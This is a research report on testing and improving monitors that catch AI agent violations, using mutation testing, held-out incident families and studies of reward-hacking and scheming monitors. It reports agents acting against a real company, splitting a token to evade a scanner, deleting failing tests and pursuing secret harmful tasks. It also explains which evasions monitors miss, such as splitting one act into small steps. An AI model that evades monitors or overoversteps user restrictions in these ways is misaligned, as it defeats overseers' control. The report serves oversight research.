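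*Detection Is Better Than Cure* (Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues, 2023) covered more than 300 Microsoft services but looked only at repairs to monitoring, classifying 579 from 2022. Engineers added a new monitor or alert in 40% of these repairs, began recording missing data in 18%, corrected the logic of an existing alert in 13%, extended an existing alert's coverage in 10% and fixed other monitor bugs in 6%.

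The 40% comes only from cases in which engineers had decided to repair the monitoring, so it isn't the share of all incidents that a new alert would have caught. In the Teams study, a missing monitor accounted for 8.6% of all incidents and about a quarter of the detection failures with a known cause.

About 45% of the new alerts were narrow, covering a very specific behavior of one service, and 29% were general health checks, such as whether the service was available. Ganatra and colleagues describe how a narrow fix can leave similar systems exposed. A service lost its connection to a database during a regional outage, and no monitor was watching for failed connections, so engineers decided to add one. Later, a second service had a similar database problem that the monitors also missed. It had many of the same monitors as the first service and shared more than 40% of its dependencies, but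 nobody had given it the new alert. After an AI incident, it would therefore be sensible to look for other agents with the same tools and permissions and consider adding the check to their monitors too.

Adding alerts one incident at a time can also produce too many. Ganatra and colleagues report that service owners mostly create specific monitors after incidents, without an overall plan, which leaves gaps and floods engineers with alerts. They call a monitor "non-actionable" if engineers investigate fewer than 10% of the incidents it reports. At a few services, more than half the monitors were non-actionable.

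An alert with the wrong logic can be as dangerous as no alert. Of the incidents that led engineers to correct alerting logic, 41% had caused an outage, compared with 26% of those that led to a new monitor. Engineers may have relied too much on the faulty alerts, or the most important services may have had more alerts to begin with.

There is good evidence that monitors are valuable overall. Monitors detected 96.7% of the recorded incidents, and incidents that customers or engineers reported took about ten times as long to detect. The 96.7% includes minor incidents that engineers ignored and leaves out problems that nobody noticed, so it isn't a detection rate in the usual sense.

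Ganatra and colleagues show how often engineers chose this remedy, but they didn't track whether the new alerts later caught anything. A company could measure this by recording which incident prompted each alert and which later incidents that alert was the first to detect. AI companies could do this from the start, while their archives are still fairly small.

### Where the comparison breaks down

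An ordinary program usually responds the same way to the same input, so one run of a regression test is normally enough to tell whether a fault has returned. AI agents vary much more. When Anthropic repeatedly continued one transcript, Claude Opus 4.7 acted against a real company in about 69% of runs. A developer who replayed the transcript once would have had about a 31% chance of seeing no violation, even though nothing had been fixed.

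Software engineers' usual treatment of flaky tests would make this worse. A developer who reran the situation three times and discarded inconsistent results, as Labuschagne and colleagues did, would have a 64% chance of discarding this case as flaky. A violation that an agent commits in only some runs is still a real problem, and the developer needs to estimate how often it happens, which can take many runs. If a new model doubles the rate of a violation from 10% to 20%, a developer needs about 200 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

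The comparison works better for a monitor that reads stored transcripts. A fixed rule always gives the same result on the same transcript, so a builder can rerun it on the whole archive after each edit and attribute any change in the results to that edit. A language model with a rubric may give different verdicts on the same transcript, so the builder has to repeat the test before concluding that an edit helped.

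Deciding what counts as a pass is also harder. Meyer recommends that a computer determine the result of every test automatically, which is easy when the correct answer is 5. But reviewers often have to judge whether a user's message gave an agent permission to publish something, and careful reviewers may disagree.

Google could save computing because its engineers knew which code depended on which, but developers don't know how a language model's behaviors depend on each other. Further training to fix one behavior can change others that seem unrelated, so the new model may commit violations that the old one never did. Developers therefore can't safely skip an old evaluation after a change of model just because the previous model always passed it.

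## Can altered copies of past failures test and widen a set of checks?

Mutation testing can show whether a check that never flags anything still works. It also gives a builder with a small archive many more cases, though their usefulness depends on how closely they resemble real ones.

### How mutation testing works

A tool makes many altered copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a plus sign replaced with a minus sign or a deleted statement. The tool runs the existing tests on every mutant and counts those that fail at least one test. Engineers then set aside the equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original program.

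Suppose a program returns the larger of two numbers, $a$ and $b$. If $a > b$ it returns $a$, and otherwise it returns $b$. Its only test enters 5 and 5 and expects 5. One mutant uses $a < b$, so it returns the smaller number, but the test still passes. The programmer learns that the program needs a test with two different numbers. Another mutant uses $a \geq b$, which gives the right answer for every pair of numbers, so no test could detect it.

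If there are $M$ mutants, of which $E$ are equivalent and the tests detect $D$, then

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{D}{M-E}$$

For example, tests that detect 72 of 100 mutants score 80% (72 of 90) if 10 of the mutants are equivalent. If nobody notices those 10, the score looks like 72%. No program can recognize every equivalent mutant, so people have to check for them by hand or accept a score that is somewhat too low.

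Real faults are often more complicated than one changed symbol. In 1978, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward proposed the coupling hypothesis, the idea that tests that detect simple faults will also detect most complex ones. If this is true, a high mutation score is good evidence that tests can detect real faults.

### Do mutants stand in for real faults?

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined 357 faults that programmers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, the researchers compared the existing tests with the same tests plus one that exposed the fault. If the added test also detected a mutant that the existing tests had missed, they counted the fault as coupled to mutants.

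By this standard, 73% of the faults were coupled. Of the other 95 faults, 25 would have needed a stronger version of a standard alteration and 7 a new kind of alteration. The researchers found no suitable alteration for the remaining 63, most of which came from a wrong or oversimplified algorithm that programmers had to modify or rewrite.

Some of the coupling arises because a new test runs more of the program. Added tests that ran lines no earlier test had run detected 28 new mutants on average, compared with 2 for added tests that ran no new lines, about 40% of which detected none.

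Just and colleagues also automatically generated 35,141 sets of tests. Sets with higher mutation scores were more likely to detect the real faults. This correlation was usually moderate or strong, and it was stronger than the one for line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run.

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, suspected that this correlation came mostly from the number of tests. A larger set detects more mutants and more real faults because it contains more tests. They used about 300 real faults in Java and C programs and drew 10,000 random sets of tests for each fault. When the sets varied in size, most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among sets of the same size, the correlations fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

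The reason is that very few mutants resemble any particular fault. For a typical fault, Papadakis and colleagues found at least one mutant that imitated it closely, but only about 1% of all mutants behaved much like it. The other 99% add noise to the score. Suppose 10 of 1,000 mutants resemble a fault. A set of tests that detects those 10 and 600 others scores 61%, while a set that detects none of the 10 but 700 of the others scores 70%, even though it would probably miss the fault.

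*How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* found a similar pattern using a different measure based on how many tests fail and why. About 10% of the 32,002 mutants were strongly coupled to real faults, and about half of the 144 real faults had at least one such mutant.

High scores were still useful in the study by Papadakis and colleagues. They compared the top-scoring 10% of test sets with random sets of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the top-scoring sets were more likely to detect the fault, by an average of 11 percentage points for the Java faults and 46 for the C faults. The difference was not significant for 40% of the Java faults and 13% of the C faults.

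Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* that researchers shouldn't hold the number of tests fixed. Engineers usually detect more mutants by adding tests, so small test sets that detect many mutants hardly exist in practice. The paper is partly a defense of earlier work by Just, one of its authors, but the argument is reasonable.

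The two earlier studies can both be right, because they disagree mostly by answering different questions. Just and colleagues found that a test that exposes a real fault usually detects new mutants as well. Papadakis and colleagues found that the mutation score only weakly predicts the detection of a particular fault once the number of tests is fixed. For someone building a monitor, a missed mutant is therefore a useful clue about what to fix, but a monitor that scores 80% won't necessarily catch 80% of real violations.

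### What mutants changed at Google

Google uses mutants mainly to point out possible gaps in tests. During code review, its system shows developers individual mutants that their tests failed to detect. It doesn't report a mutation score, which developers would find hard to act on. The system alters only lines that the developer has just changed and that the tests already run, makes one mutant per line, and shows no more than seven per file.

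Google had to choose which mutants to show developers. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović and Ivanković, 2021) reports that developers initially judged 85% of the mutants they saw to be unproductive. Google now uses their feedback to filter out such mutants, including changes to statements that only write to a log.

*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) analyzed almost 15 million mutants from six years of use. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more test code they changed when they next edited it (a rank correlation of 0.9). There was no such increase for files where developers saw only line coverage. Tests also became better at detecting new mutants, so developers weren't just writing tests for the specific mutants they had seen. But teams chose whether to use the system, so the comparison wasn't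 randomized.

The researchers also looked at past changes that had introduced serious bugs. They conclude that the system would have shown developers a mutant that existing tests missed but the tests written for the eventual fix detected. Writing a test for that mutant might have exposed the bug before release.

Standard alterations such as swapped symbols don't draw on a company's own history. *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020), a study at Facebook, used a partly automated process to learn which alterations were worth making and where to apply them. A follow-up study at the company, since renamed Meta, started from recorded failures.

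### Making mutants from recorded privacy faults

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a system that turns a known fault into similar faults elsewhere and then writes tests for them. Meta used it on seven platforms, including Instagram and WhatsApp, in late 2024, starting from privacy faults the company had found during development.

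ACH works through one class (a unit of program code) at a time, using the language model Llama 3.1:

1. The model reads the class, its existing tests and the code change from a past privacy fault. It writes a new version of the class containing a similar fault.
2. ACH discards the new version if it doesn't build or if an existing test already detects the fault.
3. ACH removes exact copies of the original, then asks the model whether the new version behaves differently.
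4. The model writes a test that should pass on the original class and fail on the mutant. ACH runs the test on both and keeps it only if it does.

The table shows how many cases remained at each stage.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Classes examined | 10,795 |
| Altered versions generated | 31,677 |
| Versions that built and passed every existing test | 9,095 |
| Versions that the system judged to behave differently from the original | 4,660 |
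| New tests that detect a mutant | 571 |

Each of the 571 tests detects a fault that the existing tests missed, but 277 of them run no additional lines of code. A team keeping only the tests that raised line coverage would have discarded almost half of them.

Foster and colleagues checked 381 mutants by hand and found that 36% were equivalent, meaning they contained no fault. The model had recognized fewer than half of these. Often the model had only added a comment that the code contained a bug. When the system removed such comments before comparing the versions, it caught 96% of the equivalent mutants. Someone who asks a model to alter transcripts should expect a similar problem, such as an agent that announces a violation but never commits it.

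Engineers at WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of the new tests and accepted 140 (73%). They also rated 175 for relevance to privacy and judged 36% possibly or definitely relevant, including 9% definitely relevant. Although ACH started from privacy faults, most of its tests checked something else. Engineers often accepted those because the tests ran untested code or covered an awkward special case.

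The acceptance rate is limited evidence of quality. It was 56% at WhatsApp and 90% at Messenger, although WhatsApp's engineers rated the tests slightly more relevant than Messenger's did, so the rate may partly reflect how strict each team was. Acceptance also doesn't show that any of the tests later caught a real privacy fault. The reviews took place in December 2024, the last month of the study, which left little time to find out.

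### Altering incident transcripts

The same method can directly test a monitor for overfitting. A builder takes the transcript of a past violation, changes one thing and checks whether the monitor still flags it.

In an invented example, a builder alters each of 20 archived incident transcripts in six ways, making 120 mutants. A reviewer finds that 15 no longer contain a violation. The monitor flags 84 of the other 105, so its mutation score is 80%. The score might differ between types of alteration.

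| Alteration | Mutants that still contain a violation | Flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the people, projects and files | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Perform the same act with a different tool | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| Add an excuse to the agent's reasoning | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| Move the user's restriction much earlier in the session | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Act on a different target | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| Split the act into several small steps | 18 | 10 | 56% |
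| Total | 105 | 84 | 80% |

The last alteration is the most informative. It imitates the OpenAI agent that split an authentication token to get past a scanner, and this monitor misses almost half of such cases. The builder would not have seen this weakness from the overall score of 80%, and now knows to have the monitor consider several actions together.

Changing the target produced 13 of the 15 harmless mutants, because the new target was often one the user had allowed. If the builder had left all 15 in the calculation and the monitor had correctly ignored them, the score would have looked like 70%. Worse, the builder might have changed the monitor to flag permitted actions. Someone therefore has to read the mutants the monitor missed before changing the monitor.

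The 105 mutants also contain less information than 105 separate incidents. Petrović and colleagues found that tests that detect one mutant on a line of code usually detect the others on that line, and a monitor's results on copies of one transcript may be linked in the same way. If the results for the 105 mutants were independent, the monitor's true score on such mutants could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%. If the monitor tended to get all the copies of an incident right or all of them wrong, the range would be closer to the one for 20 cases, about 56% to 94%.

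Making a believable mutant can take work. If the agent uses a different tool, the tool's output has to change, and so may everything the agent does afterwards. The most reliable method is to run the altered actions in a copy of the original environment and record the real results. Without such a copy, a person or a language model has to write the missing results, and a monitor might then react to an inconsistency instead of the violation.

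Altered copies of past failures can widen a check as well as test it. The builder can add the copies that the check missed to the examples in a rubric or use them to train a classifier. It is sensible to reserve some incidents and at least one type of alteration for the final measurement.

Altering copies of past failures does little to cover new kinds of violation. Six altered copies of an unauthorized pull request are still unauthorized pull requests, and they don't help a builder catch an agent that sends false tips to the police. For the same reason, altered copies should never count as incidents in a Good–Turing estimate. If each one-off violation had six copies, no kind would appear only once, and the formula would put the chance of a new kind at zero.

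### Removing the violation

The reverse test keeps the surface details of an incident but removes what made it a violation, as in the version of OpenAI's pull request where the user later approves GitHub. A monitor that still flags a repaired copy is reacting to the surface details.

If a monitor flags all 20 original incidents and also 5 of the 20 repaired copies, it can distinguish the violation from its surroundings in at most 15 cases, even though a test on the originals alone would have shown a perfect result.

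*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how misleading such a result can be. Mohammadi built a simulated customer-support desk where an agent looks up orders and issues refunds according to a written procedure. A scripted agent that always follows the procedure produced 100 correct transcripts. Mohammadi then made 300 faulty transcripts by adding a single fault to a correct run, with 50 for each of six fault types, such as issuing a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible. The software replayed the altered actions in the simulated environment, so the tool results were genuine.

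He tested fixed rules and several language-model judges. For each, he calculated the share of faulty transcripts it flagged minus the share of their correct originals it flagged. This paired difference is zero for a judge that can't tell the two apart. It uses only the 251 faulty transcripts whose originals were also in the test, so it doesn't exactly equal the difference between the other two columns.

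| Judge | Faulty transcripts flagged | Correct transcripts flagged | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 67% | 0% | 60 points |
| 14-billion-parameter model that saw only the request and final reply | 61% | 33% | 16 points |
| The same model, shown every step and told to check each one | 86% | 0% | 83 points |
| 8-billion-parameter model, with the same view and instruction | 99% | 100% | −1 point |

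The smallest model looks best in the first column because it flagged almost everything. The judge that was given only the reply also looks better than it was. Four of the six fault types didn't change the reply, so it had no way to detect them, but it still flagged between 34% and 76% of them and flagged their correct originals just as often.

Even the best judge did badly on one fault type, which the average doesn't show. This fault added a false promise to the final reply, using one of four sentences. The judge caught all 8 cases that used an apology with a voucher, but only 1 of the 42 that used the other three sentences. A builder who had tested only the voucher sentence would have thought the judge excellent at catching false promises. Each kind of alteration is therefore worth writing in several ways.

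The models in this study were small and old by the standards of late 2026, and they judged only one simulated workplace. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current monitors, but the case for pairing doesn't depend on the model.

### Altering the agents' permissions

A builder can also alter the system that produces the transcripts. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) does this with ten systems in which several agents divide up the work. In one, a triage agent passes customers either to an agent that changes seat bookings or to one that answers common questions and isn't allowed to change seats. An altered copy of the system, called a mutant, might remove that restriction, give an agent the wrong tool or delete an agent's instructions.

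The researchers made 1,084 mutants using 14 types of alteration. Each test was a request to the system. They ran it three times on the original and three times on each relevant mutant, and took the majority result. They compared a full set of tests, which covers every agent, tool, handoff and restriction, with three smaller sets meant to represent common practice. The table shows how often each set detected a change in tools, handoffs or blocked calls, and how often it exposed a call to a forbidden tool.

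| Tests | Changed tools, handoffs or blocked calls | Forbidden tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Agents near the entry point, and their tools | 72% | 56% |
| One or two tests per agent | 56% | 50% |
| A random tenth of the full set | 49% | 40% |
| Full set | 100% | 100% |

The full set scores 100% by design, because the researchers counted only mutants that at least one of its tests could detect. The smaller sets score lower partly because they contain fewer tests, the effect Papadakis and colleagues warned about. The forbidden calls are still a useful finding. The tests in the smaller sets mostly involve agents doing their normal jobs, so they reveal a missing restriction only if an agent happens to overstep. A better test would be to ask the question-answering agent to change a seat and check that it can't.

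Kahani and Bagherzadeh emphasize that removed restrictions were the hardest fault to detect, with the smaller sets catching only 19% to 28%. In their setup, though, removing a restriction doesn't make the tool available, so the agent still can't use it. Mutants that give an agent a forbidden tool matter more for safety, and the smaller sets caught 49% to 62% of those.

This study tested evaluations, but a builder can use the same idea to find gaps in a monitor's test cases. The builder would delete one rule from a copy of the rubric and run the copy on all the test transcripts. If no verdict changes, the transcripts don't test that rule, and the builder needs to add a transcript that does.

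### Do artificial violations resemble natural ones?

All these methods are less useful if real violations differ from the ones that builders create. Mohammadi compared the two by letting a language model run his support desk for 60 sessions. His fixed rules and a check of the final outcome found faults in 13 sessions. In all 13, the fault was that the agent stopped before finishing the job, whereas his artificial faults were spread evenly over six types.

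The judge was also much worse at catching the natural faults. When told to check every step, it flagged 44 of the 50 artificial early stops (88%) but only 6 of the 13 natural ones (46%). In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order, then stopped and wrote a reply that sounded like a resolution. The artificial stops used a holding message instead. False alarms also rose, from none in 100 scripted transcripts to 4 in the 47 natural sessions that had passed the checks. The samples are small and the same model acted as both agent and judge, but the drop in detection is unlikely to be due to chance.

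Artificial violations can also contain clues that real ones lack. In some of Mohammadi's faulty transcripts, the agent refunded the wrong amount but its reply stated the correct one, because Mohammadi had left the original reply unchanged. A judge could catch the fault by noticing the mismatch. When the language model ran the desk, it always stated the amount it had refunded.

A similar problem could affect monitors trained on prompted examples, in which researchers tell an agent to misbehave. The agent's reasoning may mention the instruction, and a classifier or probe could learn to detect that mention instead of the violation. METR's MALT dataset contains both natural and prompted misbehavior, so researchers can use it to check whether a monitor that works on one also works on the other.

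Andrews (2005) found that automatically generated mutants were similar to real software faults, but faults that people had planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. A monitor tested only on ingenious violations that experts devised could therefore look worse than it is.

Starting from real failures doesn't guarantee realistic results either. In *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) trained two language models on 5,007 real bugs, then compared the faults the models put into OpenStack, a system for running cloud services, with faults made by fixed rules. In the 37 functions that all three methods altered, similar numbers of faults caused visible failures (18 and 22 for the models, 19 for the rules).

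The models' faults also caused different kinds of failure than the rules' faults did. In the 20 of those functions from OpenStack's computing service, the two models' faults crashed the service 6 and 5 times, while the rules' faults crashed it once. The rules' faults caused 7 silent failures, in which the system reported success but left something broken, while the models' faults caused 2 and 4. These counts are small, and the study doesn't establish which mixture is closer to real life. But anyone who asks a language model to invent violations should check whether most of them are blatant, since a monitor that catches those may still miss an agent that quietly oversteps.

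The safest use of mutants is to compare versions of a monitor and find weaknesses, while reserving some real violations to estimate the miss rate. A company with a large enough archive could also test whether mutants are a good substitute for real violations. It would set several monitors to the same false alarm rate and run them on both the mutants and the reserved violations. If the monitors that did best on the mutants also did best on the real violations, the company could rely more on mutants when real cases are scarce.

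## Do monitors fitted to known violations detect new kinds?

Monitors fitted to known violations can detect new kinds, but much less reliably than tests on familiar cases suggest. Altered copies of old incidents test whether a monitor recognizes the same violation in a new form, which is easier than recognizing a new kind. Small classifiers trained on one kind of violation in one format do worst. Strong language models that follow written instructions often do better, but this seems to depend more on the model's strength than on the form of the monitor.

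### How a monitor overfits an archive

A monitor overfits when it learns details that happened to accompany past violations instead of what made them violations. Automatic program repair can overfit in the same way, producing a patch that passes the recorded tests without fixing the fault.

Small archives make overfitting easy. Suppose a builder trains a probe on five violations and five harmless sessions, using activation vectors of 4,096 numbers. If each number were high or low at random, it would have a $2/2^{10}$, or 1 in 512, chance of separating the two groups perfectly, so about eight of the 4,096 would do so by luck. A probe that combines all the numbers can almost always fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 4,097 sessions. A perfect score on the small archive used for training is therefore no evidence that the probe has learned anything useful.

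Repeated details can mislead a classifier even in larger archives. If every unauthorized publication in an archive went through GitHub, the word "GitHub" predicts a violation as well as the user's instruction does. Many of the incidents on METR's list involve Claude Mythos Preview, so a classifier trained on that list could learn to recognize how one model writes. A classifier can also succeed just by recognizing the source of each session if the violations come from an incident log and the harmless sessions come from ordinary customer traffic.

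Near-copies in the training data give one incident too much weight. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs, so a classifier's training data would include that company's name four times if it contained all four runs.

An archive can also teach a monitor to recognize success instead of misconduct. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that deletes a failing test. If another test still fails, the cheating failed, and a builder who collects only successful cheats would label the session harmless. Jiang and colleagues found that monitors were substantially better when the training labels counted failed attempts as well as successful ones. This is a good reason to include failed attempts in an archive, even though they rarely cause the harm that gets an incident recorded.

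### Why a random split hides the problem

Builders commonly hold out a random fifth of their data for testing and train on the rest. This works poorly when the data contain near-copies. If the data include four runs against the same company, any run in the test set has a 99% chance of having at least one of the others in the training set, so the monitor can pass the test by memorizing details of the company.

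The remedy is to hold out whole families of related incidents. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 public datasets, with about 105,000 prompts in total, to measure how much difference this makes for probes that detect malicious prompts, such as requests for dangerous information and instructions hidden in emails. These are attacks on a model rather than violations by an agent, but the testing problem is the same.

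Fomin reports results as AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With random splits, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, reached 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn, the AUC fell to 0.912, which means the probe ranked 8.8% of pairs wrongly instead of 0.4%. Probes on three other models also scored above 0.99 with random splits, but between 0.83 and 0.92 on held-out datasets.

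A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the model's activations with 97% accuracy. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognizing the dataset was enough to classify the prompt correctly. This can't fully explain the drop in performance, though, because performance also fell on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

Fomin tried to reduce overfitting by removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, but the results barely changed because other features took their place. Seven standard methods for making classifiers more general didn't close the gap either. Deleting dataset-specific words such as "GitHub" from the transcripts therefore probably won't prevent a monitor from overfitting.

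### How much to hold out

Whether a monitor detects new kinds of violations depends on what counts as a kind. Jiang and colleagues trained their monitor on 133,009 coding sessions from 375 programming problems and tested it on 315 other problems. It reached an average AUC of 0.997, so it had clearly not memorized the problems. However, the agents cheated in the same ways in both sets. Where agents could edit the tests, 98% of the cheating sessions on the held-out problems involved changing them. The result is strong evidence that the monitor can recognize familiar cheating on new problems, but it provides little evidence about whether the monitor can recognize new ways to cheat.

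Fomin also held out whole categories of attack. For direct harmful requests, accuracy fell from 71% with one dataset held out to 45% with the entire category held out. For jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) and hidden instructions, it fell by only about one percentage point, so training on other datasets of supposedly the same kind had hardly helped. Examples that share a label may have little in common, which is another reason to group violations by whether a single check can catch them.

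For an incident archive, the procedure would look like this:

1. Put all runs and altered copies of an incident in the same group.
2. Combine groups that one check could catch into families.
3. Leave out one family, then build the monitor and choose its alarm threshold using only the others.
4. Test the monitor on the missing family and on harmless sessions that resemble it.
5. Repeat for every family and report each result separately.

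A builder who adjusts the monitor's threshold after seeing the held-out cases has used those cases to build the monitor, which is easy to overlook. Whoever writes a rubric shouldn't read the held-out cases first. Even then, the training data of the language model that applies the rubric may include accounts of a well-known incident.

Results are imprecise for a family of violations with only a few incidents, so the procedure is better at revealing a monitor's serious failures than at showing that the monitor can detect new kinds of violations.

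### Training on one kind and testing on another

Yang and colleagues tested this directly with AutoMonitor-Bench, which contains 3,010 samples in pairs. Each pair has one request with two responses, one acceptable and one not. The misbehavior falls into three groups:

- Safety and permission violations include harmful answers and insecure code.
- Sycophancy and bias cover cases in which a misleading hint changes a model's correct answer to a wrong one.
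- Specification gaming means appearing to complete a task by exploiting a loophole, such as writing code that returns the expected test results without doing the calculation.

These groups are broader than violations by agents, but they are different enough to show whether training on one helps with another.

The researchers first tested 22 models without training them. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on various parts of a separate collection of 153,581 examples.

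Training on insecure code cut the miss rate for insecure code from 59% to 0%, with a false alarm rate of 3%. But it raised the miss rate for specification gaming in code from 49% to 86%. When the model was trained on the whole collection, that miss rate was 70%. Yang and colleagues describe specification gaming as unseen in this case too, so more data about other kinds of violation did not make up for the missing kind.

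Training on sycophancy in question answering had the opposite effect. The model missed few violations in almost every category, but its false alarm rates were between 0.64 and 0.93, so it caught new kinds mainly by flagging most inputs.

The researchers repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model and found a similar pattern of misses. Their figures for specification gaming in code also help explain this pattern. The table shows the share of violations flagged, calculated from the miss rates.

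| Training data for the 8-billion-parameter model | Gaming responses flagged | Harmless responses flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 47% | 10 points |
| Insecure code | 10% | 1% | 9 points |
| Sycophancy in question answering | 85% | 79% | 6 points |
| Harmful answers to questions | 56% | 19% | 37 points |

The untrained model could barely tell gaming from honest work. Training on insecure code made it flag much less, while training on sycophancy made it flag nearly everything. Neither changed its ability to tell the two apart very much. The jump in misses after training on insecure code therefore comes mostly from the model flagging less overall.

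After training on harmful answers, the model caught about as much specification gaming as before with less than half the false alarms, even though it had not been trained on gaming. Yang and colleagues conclude that generalization to specification gaming is weak or negative, which is a fair summary of the miss rates but too pessimistic about this case.

The experiment is a poor guide to the best monitors of late 2026. The trained models were small, and the researchers used one training method, which adjusts a small set of added weights in a single pass through the data. They also created much of the misbehavior by planting misleading hints in existing test questions, because it is often impossible to tell natural gaming from incompetence. Like other artificial examples, the resulting misbehavior may differ from real violations.

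### When a few examples carry over

Earlier work on jailbreaks was more encouraging. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) started with one example of each of six attack strategies. A language model wrote many similar attacks, and the researchers used them to train a guard model that screens prompts. The guard blocked most further attacks, including unseen altered versions. Matching prompts against fixed text patterns worked well on the original attacks but less well on the altered ones.

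The altered attacks still used the same basic strategies. For example, one strategy was to encode a harmful request, and the altered version used Morse code instead of the original ciphers. The study is good evidence that one example can cover a family of attacks, but it didn't test whether examples of six strategies help against a seventh.

More recently, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, collected examples of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a test or scoring rule without doing the intended task. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, another 4-billion-parameter model, as a monitor on examples from five sources and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until each source had been held out once.

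| Source held out | AUC before training | AUC after training on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Jozdien (code and literary questions) | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| MALT (agents' software and research tasks) | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| Countdown-Code (arithmetic puzzles with an editable checker) | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| TRACE (coding agents) | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| Matonski (prompts that tempt models to cheat) | 0.977 | 0.982 |
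| School of Reward Hacks (short tasks with flawed scoring rules) | 0.869 | 0.729 |

Five of the six results improved, and the average rose from 0.859 to 0.895, so training on known cases can help with data from other sources. However, the sources share several types of cheating, so this test is easier than one with a completely new kind of violation. A builder also couldn't have predicted which source's result would get worse.

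Performance fell much further with a bigger change, from one response format to another. Quan and colleagues trained one version of the model on free-form responses and another on multiple-choice questions. Each scored above 0.99 on new examples in its own format. On the other format, both scored slightly below 0.5, which is no better than guessing and worse than the untrained model. Only the multiple-choice questions included sycophancy, so the format may not be the only cause.

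Training also made the classifier more confident in some of its mistakes. On held-out sources, a measure that heavily penalizes confident errors rose from 0.55 to 1.37 on average, even though the rankings improved. In a cascade that sends only uncertain cases to a stronger model, a new kind of violation that the classifier confidently classifies as harmless would never reach that model.

The training method may be partly responsible for the failures. The models in the table learned to answer yes or no immediately. When Quan and colleagues instead rewarded the model for reasoning first and then giving an accurate probability, its AUC on School of Reward Hacks no longer fell by 0.140. It rose by about 0.018, though this gain wasn't statistically significant.

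Probes have similarly mixed results. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any one of five types of truth also worked on the other four. They did poorly on sycophantic lies and on cases where researchers had told the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement went against the user's expectations. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes that differed mainly in their training data. One, trained on bare factual statements, could struggle with ordinary chat. Builders should therefore test a probe on the kind of session it will monitor before relying on it.

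### Do rubrics overfit less than trained classifiers?

A rubric is less prone to overfitting, because a page of instructions can't hold the details of thousands of transcripts. The language model that applies the rubric can also use general knowledge about what counts as cheating or theft.

The results from Quan and colleagues seem to support this. They gave several models a fixed instruction to look for reward hacking, with no additional training. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had an average AUC of 0.951 across the six sources, compared with 0.895 for the trained 4-billion-parameter model on sources it hadn't seen. But Gemini is a stronger model, so the comparison doesn't show that instructions are better than training. Four of the strongest untrained models were also 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE than on the other sources. MALT and TRACE contain long sessions with tools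 and are the sources most like an agent monitor's real work.

Fomin compared two monitors built on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. When prompted with written instructions and three examples, the model detected 46% of hidden instructions with a false alarm rate of 3.5%. A probe trained on the model's activations detected 68% at nearly the same false alarm rate, even on datasets it was not trained on. For a model this small, training a probe worked better than prompting.

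Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, made a similar comparison with a stronger model, Kimi K2.6. They wrote a definition of scheming, had language models generate 2,000 artificial transcripts from it, and used these to choose or train monitors. They tested the monitors on transcripts of agents working in real software environments, half of which contained a secret harmful task. Choosing the best of 15 prompts improved results considerably over a minimal prompt. Rewriting the prompt further or training the model added no significant gain. This small pilot used only one model, but it suggests that a rubric and a trained classifier can perform similarly when they use the same strong model and examples.

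Rubrics can also overfit with repeated revision. In their main experiment, Storf and colleagues tried the 15 prompts on three leading models and tested the best combinations on 7,500 transcripts. The chosen monitors caught about 86% of the scheming, averaged over false alarm rates from 0 to 20%. With one exception, further revision by people or software either didn't help or made results worse. The researchers stopped revising by hand after three rounds because fixing some mistakes was causing others. After reading the revised prompts, they suggest that the changes increasingly targeted quirks of the artificial transcripts.

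When the researchers tuned a monitor on 1,000 more realistic transcripts, taken from the test environments, it scored 81%, no better than the monitors tuned on artificial ones. They recommend writing varied prompts and choosing the one that does best on the available examples, without tuning it further. Their test covered new tasks and environments, but all the harmful tasks fitted the definition they had started with, so it doesn't show how the monitors would handle harmful behavior outside that definition.

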